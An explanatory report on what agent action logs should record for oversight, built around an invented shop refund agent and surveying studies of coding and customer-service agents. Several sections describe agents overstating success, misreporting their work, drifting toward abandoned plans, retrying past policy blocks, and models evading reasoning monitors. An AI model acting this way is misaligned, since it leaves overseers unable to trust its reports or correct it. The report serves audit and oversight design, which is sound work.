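# Agent action logs for oversight: what dashboards, governance systems and auditors need from the data

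## Agent action logs and the people and systems that read them

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps by acting on other programs, for example to edit files, send messages, change records or move money. The person who set the task usually does not watch each step. An agent action log is the time-ordered, machine-readable record of what the agent did and the results. Managers, control programs, investigators and auditors all use the log, but they need different information from it.

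A language model alone produces only text, and another program has to read that text and act on it for it to have an effect. Engineers call this surrounding software the harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its state, how it recovers from failures and when a run must stop. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Some papers call roughly the same software a "scaffold" or "scaffolding".

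A tool call is one request by the agent to a program outside the model. The model writes the name of a tool and the values the tool needs, for instance a refund tool, an order number and an amount. The harness, which is the software around the model, parses that text, checks whether the call is allowed, passes it to the payment system and returns the answer to the model, which then produces its next step. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) conclude in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that permissions, records and stopping points are properties of the harness, not of the model alone.

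Consider an invented online shop whose agent handles complaints. A customer writes that a lamp from order 4817 arrived broken. The lamp cost 60 euros. The shop allows the agent to refund up to 50 euros without asking; above that, an employee has to approve. The agent looks up the order, refunds the 60 euros, edits the order note and emails the customer. In simplified form, the log of that session has four action records:

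| Record | Time | Tool call | Target and values | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 10:02:11 | read_order | order 4817 | returned two items, 85.00 EUR in total |
| a2 | 10:02:19 | issue_refund | order 4817, 60.00 EUR | harness held the call; employee E-12 approved it at 10:09:40; payment provider returned refund number R-9034 |
| a3 | 10:09:43 | edit_order_note | order 4817, "Lamp broken in transit, refunded" | order system saved the note |
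| a4 | 10:09:47 | send_email | customer C-338 | mail server accepted the message |

### The plan, the log and the self-report

The finished session leaves a stated plan, a log of executed tool calls and a self-report, which are three accounts of the same work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these accounts across 5,851 sessions of coding agents. In the shop, the model wrote its stated plan before it acted, saying it would look up the order, refund the lamp, add a note and write to the customer. The action log is the table above. The self-report is the closing message to the shop's staff: "The lamp arrived broken, so I have refunded it, updated the order and let the customer know."

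The model composes the plan and the self-report. The harness writes the log as the calls pass through it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich build their whole study on this difference in authorship, since it lets them check both pieces of narration against a record that the narrator did not write. (In their sessions a self-report referred to about one action in eleven.)

The model's words do get into the log, though, as values inside tool calls. The harness can confirm that the agent sent the text "Lamp broken in transit" to the order system at 10:09:43, but not that the carrier broke the lamp. Similarly, when a harness offers the model a task-list tool, the model's plan is logged as a tool call but is still its own account of its intentions.

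*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) specifies that the harness should log two events for each tool call, one with the arguments before the tool runs and one with the result afterwards, linked by a shared identifier. If the payment system never responds, the log contains a request without a result, and someone at the shop can check whether the money left. If the harness logged only successful calls, there would be no record of the request.

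Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, made the early case for activity logs kept outside the agent. They examined three measures: identifiers that mark a request as coming from an agent, real-time monitoring, and logs of an agent's inputs and outputs. They placed the logs with the deployer (the company that runs the agent for its users) and with tool providers, because these parties already see the traffic. A deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool changed the agent's overall behaviour, while a tool provider's log may reveal more about the effects of the tool itself. In the shop's case, the harness's log and the payment provider's ledger both record the same 60 euros, and different parties hold them. Chan and colleagues offered these measures as options for further study and did not call for immediate adoption. They also noted that people who run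 a downloaded model on their own hardware have no deployer to log what it does.

### Debugging trace, action log, audit trail

Many agent systems already record a good deal, mostly so that developers can find out why a run failed. These debugging traces hold prompts, model replies, intermediate reasoning, tool calls and errors, in whatever detail helps to reproduce the fault. Even a very large trace may be useless to anyone else. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, manuals and governance documents on agents. They found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces, 6 a pause or check before a consequential action, and 2 a way to undo or repair an action. Their sample favours documents rich in technical detail, one person did the coding, and companies may well have controls that they do not publish. But their criticism of the traces is persuasive even without the counts. A tool history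 can show that the agent sent a message but omit which user request justified the recipient or which policy allowed it.

An action log is narrower than a trace and stricter in form, with one record per tool call and the same named fields in every record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, matches levels of detail to purposes. Records of whole runs support a coarse audit, records of steps support debugging, and records of tool calls with their parameters support safety enforcement. Token-by-token records are the most detailed and require the most resources. An action log records at the tool-call level, so it omits much of the model's reasoning, but a program can compare its entries.

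The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines an *audit log* as any chronological record of system activities, while an *audit trail* must be sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation from inception to result. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds two conditions: the trail must link technical events to approvals and responsible people, and any later tampering must be detectable. The paper covers a model's life cycle from training data to deployment, and its event types do not include an agent's tool calls, but both conditions also apply to agents. In the shop, an action log contains refund R-9034. An audit trail also contains the version of the 50-euro rule then in force, the employee who approved the exception and the manager responsible for the rule. The shop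 stores all of this so that nobody can change the approval time without detection.

### Five readers and their questions

Shop managers use a dashboard to see how many refunds the agent issued, how often, and how those figures compare with other activity in the shop. To count refunds, the dashboard needs an action type from a fixed list, a time, an amount with its currency, and an outcome, so that it can exclude blocked refunds from the total. The comparison needs data from outside the refund records, such as the number of orders or complaints in the same period. With that data, a manager can tell whether forty refunds in a day are a serious problem or the ordinary result of a sale. Individual records matter little here, and the dashboard does not need the customer's name.

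The **policy engine** is the program that allows, blocks or holds a proposed action according to set rules, and it has to finish before the refund runs. In Open Policy Agent, a widely available engine that Kainan and Hershman describe, the calling software supplies structured data and the engine returns a decision. The engine does not create the fields it compares, so if the proposed call has no amount, the engine cannot check it against the 50-euro limit.

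Checking an agent's tool calls need not slow it much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on Aegis, a checkpoint that scans each tool call and allows it, blocks it, or marks it pending and sends it to a person. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added 8.3 milliseconds at the median and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Although the gap is large, an independent measurement would be useful because members of the same group built Aegis.

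An engine of this kind also adds to the log, recording each decision and the rule behind it for later readers. Chan and colleagues separate real-time monitoring from logging because a filter can stop a harmful action without storing anything. But the shop's engine does need some history, because two 30-euro refunds on the same order, seconds apart, would each pass a 50-euro limit. Only a rule that adds up earlier refunds will catch them.

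**The reviewer.** Because 60 is more than 50, the harness holds record a2 and sends it to employee E-12 for approval. Shi and DiFranzo discuss almost exactly this case. They put the decisive check before the refund and want it to show the exact order, the final price, the items affected and any restrictions that apply. A bare "shall I proceed?" may give the reviewer too little to judge. They also object to a check that relies only on the acting model's own summary, because a reviewer who sees nothing else will miss what the model missed. So the employee should see the order total and the price of the lamp from the order system, the customer's complaint, earlier refunds on the order, and the reason for the hold.

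Asking reviewers for approval more often does not improve their decisions. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval requests lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. Reviewers need the log designer to give them a small number of actions held for approval, each with enough evidence to make a minute's thought worthwhile.

**The investigator** starts work some weeks later, when the customer's bank disputes the refund or the accounts do not add up, and has to establish what happened, in what order and on whose authority. The order matters most because, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues, harm from agents lies more in a sequence of steps than in any single step. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and tries again, after which a person approves the second version. An investigator who finds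 only the approved email cannot tell a run that was never blocked from an attempt to get round the check. The log therefore has to contain failures and retries, as well as the arguments of each action, because an investigator cannot reconstruct a refund from a record that reads "issue_refund, success" with no order number.

Authority is harder to record, because the program that makes a payment often has no information about who asked for it. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an unfinished draft at the internet standards body IETF, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe that traditional logs typically hold an entry such as "payment executed" with no link to the user's intent or to an approval. They describe a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends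 up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Even if each company's log is in good order, the traveller cannot find out which agent went wrong, or whom to ask for a refund, unless all three logs share an identifier.

Even with a very good log, investigators cannot answer every question about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts what they need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) puts most weight on the agent's context, meaning all the text the model had when it acted, because a manipulated context may vanish after the run. The four records above would look the same whether or not the customer's complaint contained hidden instructions to the agent.

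An auditor starts with a control the shop claims to have, such as employee approval of every refund above 50 euros. The auditor then checks whether an employee approved each one and whether the records are reliable. This requires data on all the refunds in the period, including any that bypassed the rule, because one well-documented refund doesn't show that the shop always followed it.

Nian and colleagues define how a missing field affects such a test. When a program checks a rule π against a log L, the result π(L) is "comply", "violate" or "undecidable" (⊥). If π depends on a field that is absent from every record that could bear on the rule, then π(L) = ⊥ however many events the log contains. Suppose the shop logged 10,000 refunds with exact amounts but never logged an approver. The auditor can list every refund above 50 euros but cannot tell whether the shop kept its own rule for any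 of them. Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, but it is still the best argument for settling the fields before the agent goes live, since nobody can later add an approver's name to a log that never held one.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* finds no sign, in the published descriptions of the tracing systems it compares, that traces are protected against later changes. Without that protection, a trace is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it. For this reason, Kühlewind and Birkholz separate the store from the agent. They write that an agent that records itself can produce useful data, but that a third party can't use that data to hold anyone accountable. They also want the services an agent calls to keep their own records, made from the requests that actually arrive. In the shop example, that record is the payment provider's entry for R-9034.

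The table sets each question against the fields that answer it. The periods are working assumptions for a shop of this kind.

| Reader | Question | Fields needed | How soon | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | How many refunds, how often, how much? | action type, time, amount, currency, outcome | within minutes | over a year, as totals |
| Dashboard | Compared with what? | agent and version; orders and complaints in the same period | within minutes | over a year, as totals |
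| Policy engine | May this action run now? | tool, order, amount, agent's permissions, earlier refunds on the order | milliseconds, before the call runs | as far back as the rules look |
| Reviewer | Should I approve this one? | exact proposed values, reason for the hold, order, complaint, applicable rule | seconds, while the call waits | until the decision, which then stays on file |
| Investigator | What happened, in what order? | record and session identifiers, times, arguments, results, blocked and repeated attempts | within hours of a complaint | as long as claims can arrive |
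| Investigator | On whose authority? | person who set the task, chain of agents, permission in force, approver | within hours of a complaint | as long as claims can arrive |
| Auditor | Did the control operate? | rule and version, decision, approver, for every action under the rule | days or weeks | the audit period and any legal minimum |
| Auditor | Can I trust the record? | who wrote it, who stores it, proof against changes, matching outside record | days or weeks | as long as the records themselves |

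The last column conflicts with the customer's privacy. Chan and colleagues point out that some harms appear only after the agent that caused them has stopped running, so logs may have to be kept long afterwards. They also warn that a detailed log of an agent is nearly a detailed log of its user. They propose giving parties different levels of access: totals for some, records without names for others, and identifiable records only for those who can show a need. This suits the five readers fairly well, since the dashboard uses totals, while the investigator of order 4817 has to know who customer C-338 is. Shi and DiFranzo add that every such view should keep the same action identifier, so that an explanation given to the customer in March and an auditor's sample in November both lead back to the same record, a2.

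### Why a paragraph cannot take the log's place

The self-report for order 4817 is accurate, but messages like it are hard to search reliably. Suppose the shop's only log was 10,000 such messages, and a manager wanted to count last month's refunds. A search for "refunded" would find the message for order 4817 but miss "The customer has their money back" and "I have reimbursed the full amount". It would also wrongly include "The customer asked to be refunded, and I explained why we could not". With structured records, the manager could count last month's entries whose action type is issue_refund and whose outcome is success.

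Filtering fails for a simpler reason. The manager wants the refunds above 50 euros, but the message contains no amount. The message uses "it" for the lamp, so the reader has to know what the lamp cost that day. E-12's approval and the seven-minute wait are also missing.

A program can also match one system's records to another's. The payment provider's ledger has a line for R-9034, 60.00 euros, and record a2 has the same number, so a program can pair the two and do the same for every refund in the month. It couldn't pair the ledger line with the phrase "I have refunded it", which contains no refund number. A refund in the ledger with no action record means that the log is incomplete or that somebody else moved the money. An action record with no ledger entry means that the customer is probably still waiting for the refund.

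A second language model could, to a degree, read the messages and fill in the fields. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to extract planned actions from agents' prose, then checked a random sample of 50 passages by hand. Of the 171 actions the model had extracted, 33 were not in the text. For the tool calls, they used a fixed rule instead, which sorted all 355,942 into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. An error rate of about one in five may be tolerable in research that reports it, but not in a refund total. Extraction also cannot recover an amount that the agent left out.

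Written accounts are still useful alongside the log. Kainan and Hershman's format for signed evidence about a piece of agent work includes an optional written summary and requires the accountable owner, the result, and the start and end times. *LEDGER* (2026) links each claim in an agent's report to the captured records that support it, so a reviewer could click on "refunded it" and arrive at a2. Log fields can't settle some questions. Kainan and Hershman's example is whether a change to a program matches a requirement written in ordinary language. In the shop's case, somebody would have to read the email to C-338 to judge whether it was polite.

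## How far an agent's written account matches its log

The self-report for order 4817 was short and accurate. Self-reports go wrong when the agent leaves out things it did or states things that its log contradicts or does not support. Researchers have measured both faults, nearly always in coding agents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for a collection of sessions from another field and rejected one candidate, GUI-Odyssey, because it stores the agent's on-screen actions but none of its text. Their data come from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded with a capture tool and agreed to share. Two other large studies of self-reports also use SWE-chat, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used a separate sample.

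### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model split each self-report into separate claims. Fixed rules or the model then matched each claim to at most one tool call. Omission is the share of tool calls that no claim matches:

Om(L, R) = 1 − (number of calls in L that some claim in R matches) / |L|

L is the log, R is the report and |L| is the number of calls in the log. For order 4817, the report's phrases "refunded it", "updated the order" and "let the customer know" match records a2, a3 and a4. Nothing in the report matches the lookup in a1, so omission is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

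Across 5,115 coding sessions that had both a report and a log, mean omission was 0.906 and the median was 0.949. These figures are good evidence that reports are brief, but they are not evidence that agents hide things. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the median report contained four claims. Each claim can match only one call, so a four-claim report on 59 calls cannot score below 1 − 4/59 = 0.93, even if every word is true and one claim ("I updated all the tests") covers twenty edits. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log.

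They also tested how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. A model was given only the report and told to list the types of action it implied, without padding the list. They compared this list with the real log using F1, a score that combines the share of guessed actions that were right with the share of real actions that the model guessed. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the average over 5,289 sessions was 0.202. Each repetition of an action counts, so a model that correctly infers that the agent read some files, but not that it read thirty, still scores low.

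A report that leaves a lot out is not a sign that something went wrong. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, a difference too small to notice in a single report.

### Drift towards the plan

An agent that departs from its plan may still describe the plan when it reports. To test for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of action types and compared them by their longest common subsequence (LCS). This is the largest number of steps that two sequences share in the same order, with other steps allowed in between. Two formulas follow:

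Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Drift = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is 0 when the agent carried out every planned step in order. Drift, which the paper calls "repair", is positive when the report matches the plan better than it matches the log. Suppose the shop's agent planned to look up the order, refund the lamp, add a note and email the customer. It did everything except add the note, but reported refunding the lamp, adding the note and emailing the customer. Three of the four planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 0.25. All three reported steps appear in the plan but only two appear in the log, so drift is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33.

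In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, median drift was exactly zero and drift was positive in 38.7% of sessions, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. They leaned towards the plan more when the agent had departed further from it. An increase of 0.1 in divergence went with an increase of about 0.08 in drift, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.548. The typical report was closer to the log when the agent had followed its plan exactly, but closer to the abandoned plan when divergence was highest.

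Some of this relationship may follow from the definitions, since both formulas contain the same plan and log. A log with few kinds of action will match both the plan and the report badly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 95% of the effect remained after controlling for the lengths of all three sequences, which addresses part of this concern but not the variety of actions. Their six action types are also broad, so running a test and running a text search count as the same step. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer should look first at planned steps that have no matching call.

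### How often reports contain false claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims but failed. They used a language model to check each claim against the log, and it found no support for 35.3% of them. They then checked 99 of the claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts. They found support for 36, while the model had found support for 66. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185.

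The study's checker model is too unreliable to show how often agents report falsely, or which agents do so more. The researchers suggest that 35.3% is a lower bound because the model's errors mostly favoured the agent, but its results are weak evidence even for a lower bound. The omission figures still hold, because a lenient checker can only overcount the calls a report mentions and so undercount omissions.

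In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked agents' reports by hand. They sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and kept 435 work reports. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and another verified the labels. They found at least one "unfaithful" claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. The lack of a test was not enough by itself, and claims that the annotators could not settle did not count. Yang and colleagues present the percentage as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

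To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers sorted a separate set of 339 claims into four categories. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the error or corrected it. The shop examples in the last column are invented.

| Category | Share of claims | A case from the coding sessions | The same fault in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the changes to the wrong repository | "The customer has the money" when the payment provider has only accepted the refund |
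| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 open to-do items when the directory held ten | "Refunded 60 euros" when the call was for 50 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating it as the cause | "The carrier broke the lamp" |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy" from a health check on the older version | Citing an approval that employee E-12 gave for another order |

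The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fall into two categories. The set consists of faults that a user noticed and the agent conceded, so it probably underrepresents subtler ones. In many of these cases the agent had also made real edits and the tests had passed, so a quick look at the session would have been reassuring.

After a challenge, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.29 further user turns (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time (median 5.57). The recorded time excludes the pauses before each user message, and therefore most of the time users spent reading and checking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, against 17.90% in a comparison sample, though failing software could explain part of the difference.

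A larger study counts only the misreports that developers objected to, so it misses cases such as a false "all tests pass" that the developer believed. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat. A language model extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and in 22.58% of these the agent had misreported the state of its work. The share of episodes involving misreporting grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of misalignment per user message fell, so the growing share does not establish that agents misreport more often than they used to. Yang and colleagues drew their challenged claims from this same category of episodes, so the two studies are not independent.

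In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) classified 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from complaints on Reddit. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent reported actions it had never taken. People post about memorable failures, so this share doesn't show how often agents do this. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe kinds of failure as the hardest to notice.

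*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzes 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer service requests for airlines, retail and telecom, and a program compares the final database with the required result. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (35.6%, or about 6% of all runs) ended with the agent claiming success, for instance by saying it had processed a refund that the database did not show. The share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani treats the effect of independent checking as a hypothesis, because only one of the three domains allowed it.

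In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field when it finishes. Advani found that the agent had entered "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry (75.8%). The runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and Advani kept only agent designs that sometimes enter "fail", so the percentage can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The finding is still relevant to log design because a status field that the agent fills in is a self-report, even though it has a fixed format and a program can count it.

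Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, give a definition of false completion that a program can apply, using two binary values. The first is 1 if the record of the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. The second is 1 if the agent's report claims or strongly implies completion. A run counts as a false completion report when the first value is 0 and the second is 1. A report that honestly admits failure or discloses a substitute counts as faithful. For example, if the shop's agent could not issue a refund, sent a voucher instead and said so, its report would pass. Their dataset has 940 unfaithful runs out of 3,210, but they adjusted the balance to train a detector, so the proportion doesn't show how common the fault is.

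### Checking a report claim by claim

These studies also suggest a procedure for checking a single report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted claims into actions ("I edited the file"), outcomes ("the bug is fixed") and non-actions ("I did not modify the settings"). In their data 62.7% of claims were actions, 32.0% outcomes and 5.3% non-actions. Each type needs a different kind of link to the log:

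1. Split the report into claims that can each be true or false alone, and label each one as an action, an outcome or a non-action.
2. For an action claim, find the call that performed the action, with the same target and values and a successful result.
3. For an outcome claim, find the call that verified the outcome. The call that was supposed to produce it is not enough.
4. For a non-action claim, search for any call that did what the agent denies doing.
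5. Mark every action or outcome claim that has no link, and every non-action claim that a call contradicts. Show the mark beside the sentence in the report.

One session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined by hand ended with the claim "All tests pass." To verify this outcome claim, a reviewer needs to find a call that ran the tests after the last edit and returned no failures. The log held twelve actions. Some read files, and every command the agent ran was a text search through the test files. No call started a test runner, so the claim is marked "no verifying call". The tests might still pass, but the agent had no test result to support its claim.

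Suppose the refund agent had instead written this message about order 4817: "I have refunded the lamp and emailed the customer. The money is back on the customer's card. I changed nothing else in the order." Records a1 to a4 stay the same.

| Claim | Type | What to look for | What the log contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have refunded the lamp" | action | a successful refund call on order 4817 | a2, 60.00 EUR, refund R-9034 | linked to a2 |
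| "and emailed the customer" | action | an email to customer C-338 | a4, accepted by the mail server | linked to a4 |
| "The money is back on the customer's card" | outcome | a later call that read the status of R-9034 | no such call | no verifying call |
| "I changed nothing else in the order" | non-action | any other call that edited order 4817 | a3, which edited the order note | contradicted by a3 |

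The edited note is harmless, but the same check would catch an agent that changed a delivery address and denied it. If the log had shown no edit, the agent's claim that it made no edit would have passed only on the assumption that the log was complete.

A call can look like the right evidence and still not support the claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code checker, kept only the summary line, and told the user that everything was clean. The line contained the number of files checked and a note that the tool had applied no fixes, which showed only that the check had run. A later run found a formatting error. Another agent tested a plugin for 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the next attempt. So the linked call has to concern the same object and version as the claim, under the same conditions,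 and its result has to be complete. In the shop, a successful refund in the payment provider's test environment would not support any claim about order 4817.

A shop also has to decide when a tool's reply is enough to confirm an agent's claim. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a standard installation command and reported that it had created a certain file. Their detector flagged the claim because no later call confirmed that the file existed, while the human annotators accepted the file as the normal effect of the command. Either rule is defensible if someone sets it in advance for each tool. The order system's reply that it saved the note could confirm the claim about the note, and a refund number could confirm "I issued the refund" but not "the money has arrived".

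Programs can do much of the linking between claims and log records when the claims contain identifiers. In the coding sessions, fixed rules such as matching a file name decided 45.2% of the verdicts on claims, and a model decided most of the rest. Agents can make this easier by writing checkable reports. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should state the object it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and what remains unverified. For order 4817, the agent could write, "Issued refund R-9034 for 60.00 euros. The payment provider accepted it. I have not checked whether the money has arrived."

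The evidence is mixed on how well language models check claims that rules cannot. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. FaithDetector receives a report and the records before it, picks out the claims and returns a verdict on each with the evidence. Over 2,356 claims it reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, the average of its F1 scores on faithful and unfaithful claims. The same model with only a one-line question reached 80.42%. FaithDetector missed 13.02% of the unfaithful claims. One author assigned the labels used as correct answers, and another verified them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may share errors with the detector.

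In Advani's study, five other models did far worse at judging whether a customer-service agent had succeeded. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one, where guessing gives 0.5. No model scored above 0.65 under any set of instructions, and the judges tended to trust confident closing language. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, though half of its flags were false alarms.

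The judges in Advani's tests were older models, and they assessed a whole run at once, while FaithDetector takes claims one at a time. That may explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the checker that failed for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also worked claim by claim. No study has compared these methods on the same reports, so a team that uses a model for linking should check a sample of its own reports by hand before relying on the model's marks.

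### Graphs that lead from a claim to its evidence

*LEDGER* turns this linking into a graph that a reviewer can click through. A tracing program runs beside an ordinary agent session and copies the transcript. A program then uses fixed rules to extract the graph's bottom layer, Trace Records, which hold the messages, tool calls, results and times. A language model groups these records into Evidence Nodes, such as a command together with its output, and groups those into Workflow Nodes, which are phases of work such as inspecting, executing, validating or claiming. Files, tables and plots have their own nodes.

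Each arrow between nodes has a type. A "produces" arrow runs from an action to the file it created, a "checked_by" arrow from a change to the test that checked it, and a "supports" arrow from evidence to a claim. A reviewer starts at a claim in the final message, follows the "supports" arrows back to the work behind it, looks for a "checked_by" arrow and opens the original record. In the shop's case, a "supports" arrow would run from a2 to "I have refunded the lamp", but none would run to "The money is back on the customer's card".

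The paper demonstrates the system on two sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the agent added a function to a software library and ran the tests, which passed. It then added protection against missing inputs, with a new test, and ran a second check. In its final message, the agent mentioned one passing run, while the graph recorded which run had covered which behaviour. In the other session, the agent analysed air-quality data, and its first script failed because an optional component was missing. The graph linked that failure and the later repairs to the finished plot.

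The paper gives two demonstrations but reports no test with reviewers, so it does not establish that they make better decisions with such a graph. The main limitation it states is that a model infers everything above the Trace Records, and the inferred structure can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. If that model were as lenient as the failed checker in the SWE-chat study, it would draw too many "supports" arrows, and a reviewer who trusted one might stop checking. The shop could avoid this for its refunds by having a program draw the arrow from the refund number alone.

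### Stated reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recount that in 2023 two research groups, led by Turpin and by Lanham, found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. The chain of thought therefore may not supply the agent's reasons, which are missing from both the log and a short report. The 2023 work concerned single answers, not long tasks. In Advani's customer-service runs, the model with the highest rate of false success was one trained to reason at length. Instead of checking the database, the agent reasoned that the requested action should have succeeded, then told the customer that it had.

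Reasoning may also become less useful to overseers as models improve. The safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 reports a substantial decrease from earlier models in "monitorability", the extent to which a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes as it reasons, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. When OpenAI tested whether models could alter their reasoning on instruction, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases for reasoning of moderate length, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that in one evaluation Astra shortened its reasoning when the testers merely told it that they were monitoring it.

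Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning, only tool calls. An action log would have recorded every step of these attacks, but a monitor of written reasoning would have had nothing to check.

OpenAI says that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, so these results do not mean that the model usually conceals what it is doing. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and overall GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. According to OpenAI's document on the later GPT-6.2 models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was better still at evading such monitoring in some tests, and both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known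 obstacles when reporting their work. If the shop's refund call failed twice before it succeeded, a report might mention only the success, whereas the log would have a record of all three attempts.

An overseer often cannot get the agent's full reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning, and the median passage was 40 characters long, which suggests a summary. Where reasoning is available, the shop can store it beside the action records, labelled as written by the model, but should not treat it as proof that an action took place.

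### The case for prose

The omission formula penalises short summaries, but a summary is useful mainly because it is short. A developer who returns after an agent has made 59 tool calls wants to know whether the bug is gone, and four sentences may serve them better than a complete list of the calls.

A log of calls also contains no reasons. Record a2 shows that the agent refunded the lamp, but not why it chose a refund over a replacement. A written reason, even a wrong one, gives an investigator something to test against the complaint and the shop's rules. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Infobae, he wrote that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hindered the work.

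Stricter checks on agents' reports could also make the reports worse. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluation which rewards only the absence of false claims favours agents that report little. For example, "I dealt with the complaint about order 4817" is almost impossible to refute but tells the shop almost nothing. They propose scoring three reports on the same work records, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should receive the same credit for the task but different scores for the reporting. So far this is a design, and they have not tested whether training on such scores would make agents' reports more accurate.

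## What laws, standards and official guidance require a log to record

The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep automatic logs, but it specifies hardly any of the fields in the shop's log of order 4817. Two voluntary technical standards give more detail. Six national cyber security agencies have also published non-binding advice on agents.

### When the AI Act's logging duties apply

The logging duties cover only "high-risk" AI systems. The classification depends on a system's purpose, so acting without supervision does not make an agent high-risk. Under Article 6 of the Act, a system is high-risk in two cases. The first is when it is a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. The second is when its intended use appears in Annex III, which includes biometrics,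 critical infrastructure, education, recruitment and the management of workers, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A system in the second group is not high-risk if its provider shows that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, but this exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

The refund agent fits neither route, so the shop has no duty under the AI Act to log the agent's actions. That could change if the shop also used it to assess customers' creditworthiness and decide who may pay in instalments, because Annex III includes credit assessment.

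The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the instalment agent, and on 2 August 2028 for systems tied to products in Annex I. The regulation's stated reason for the delay is the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

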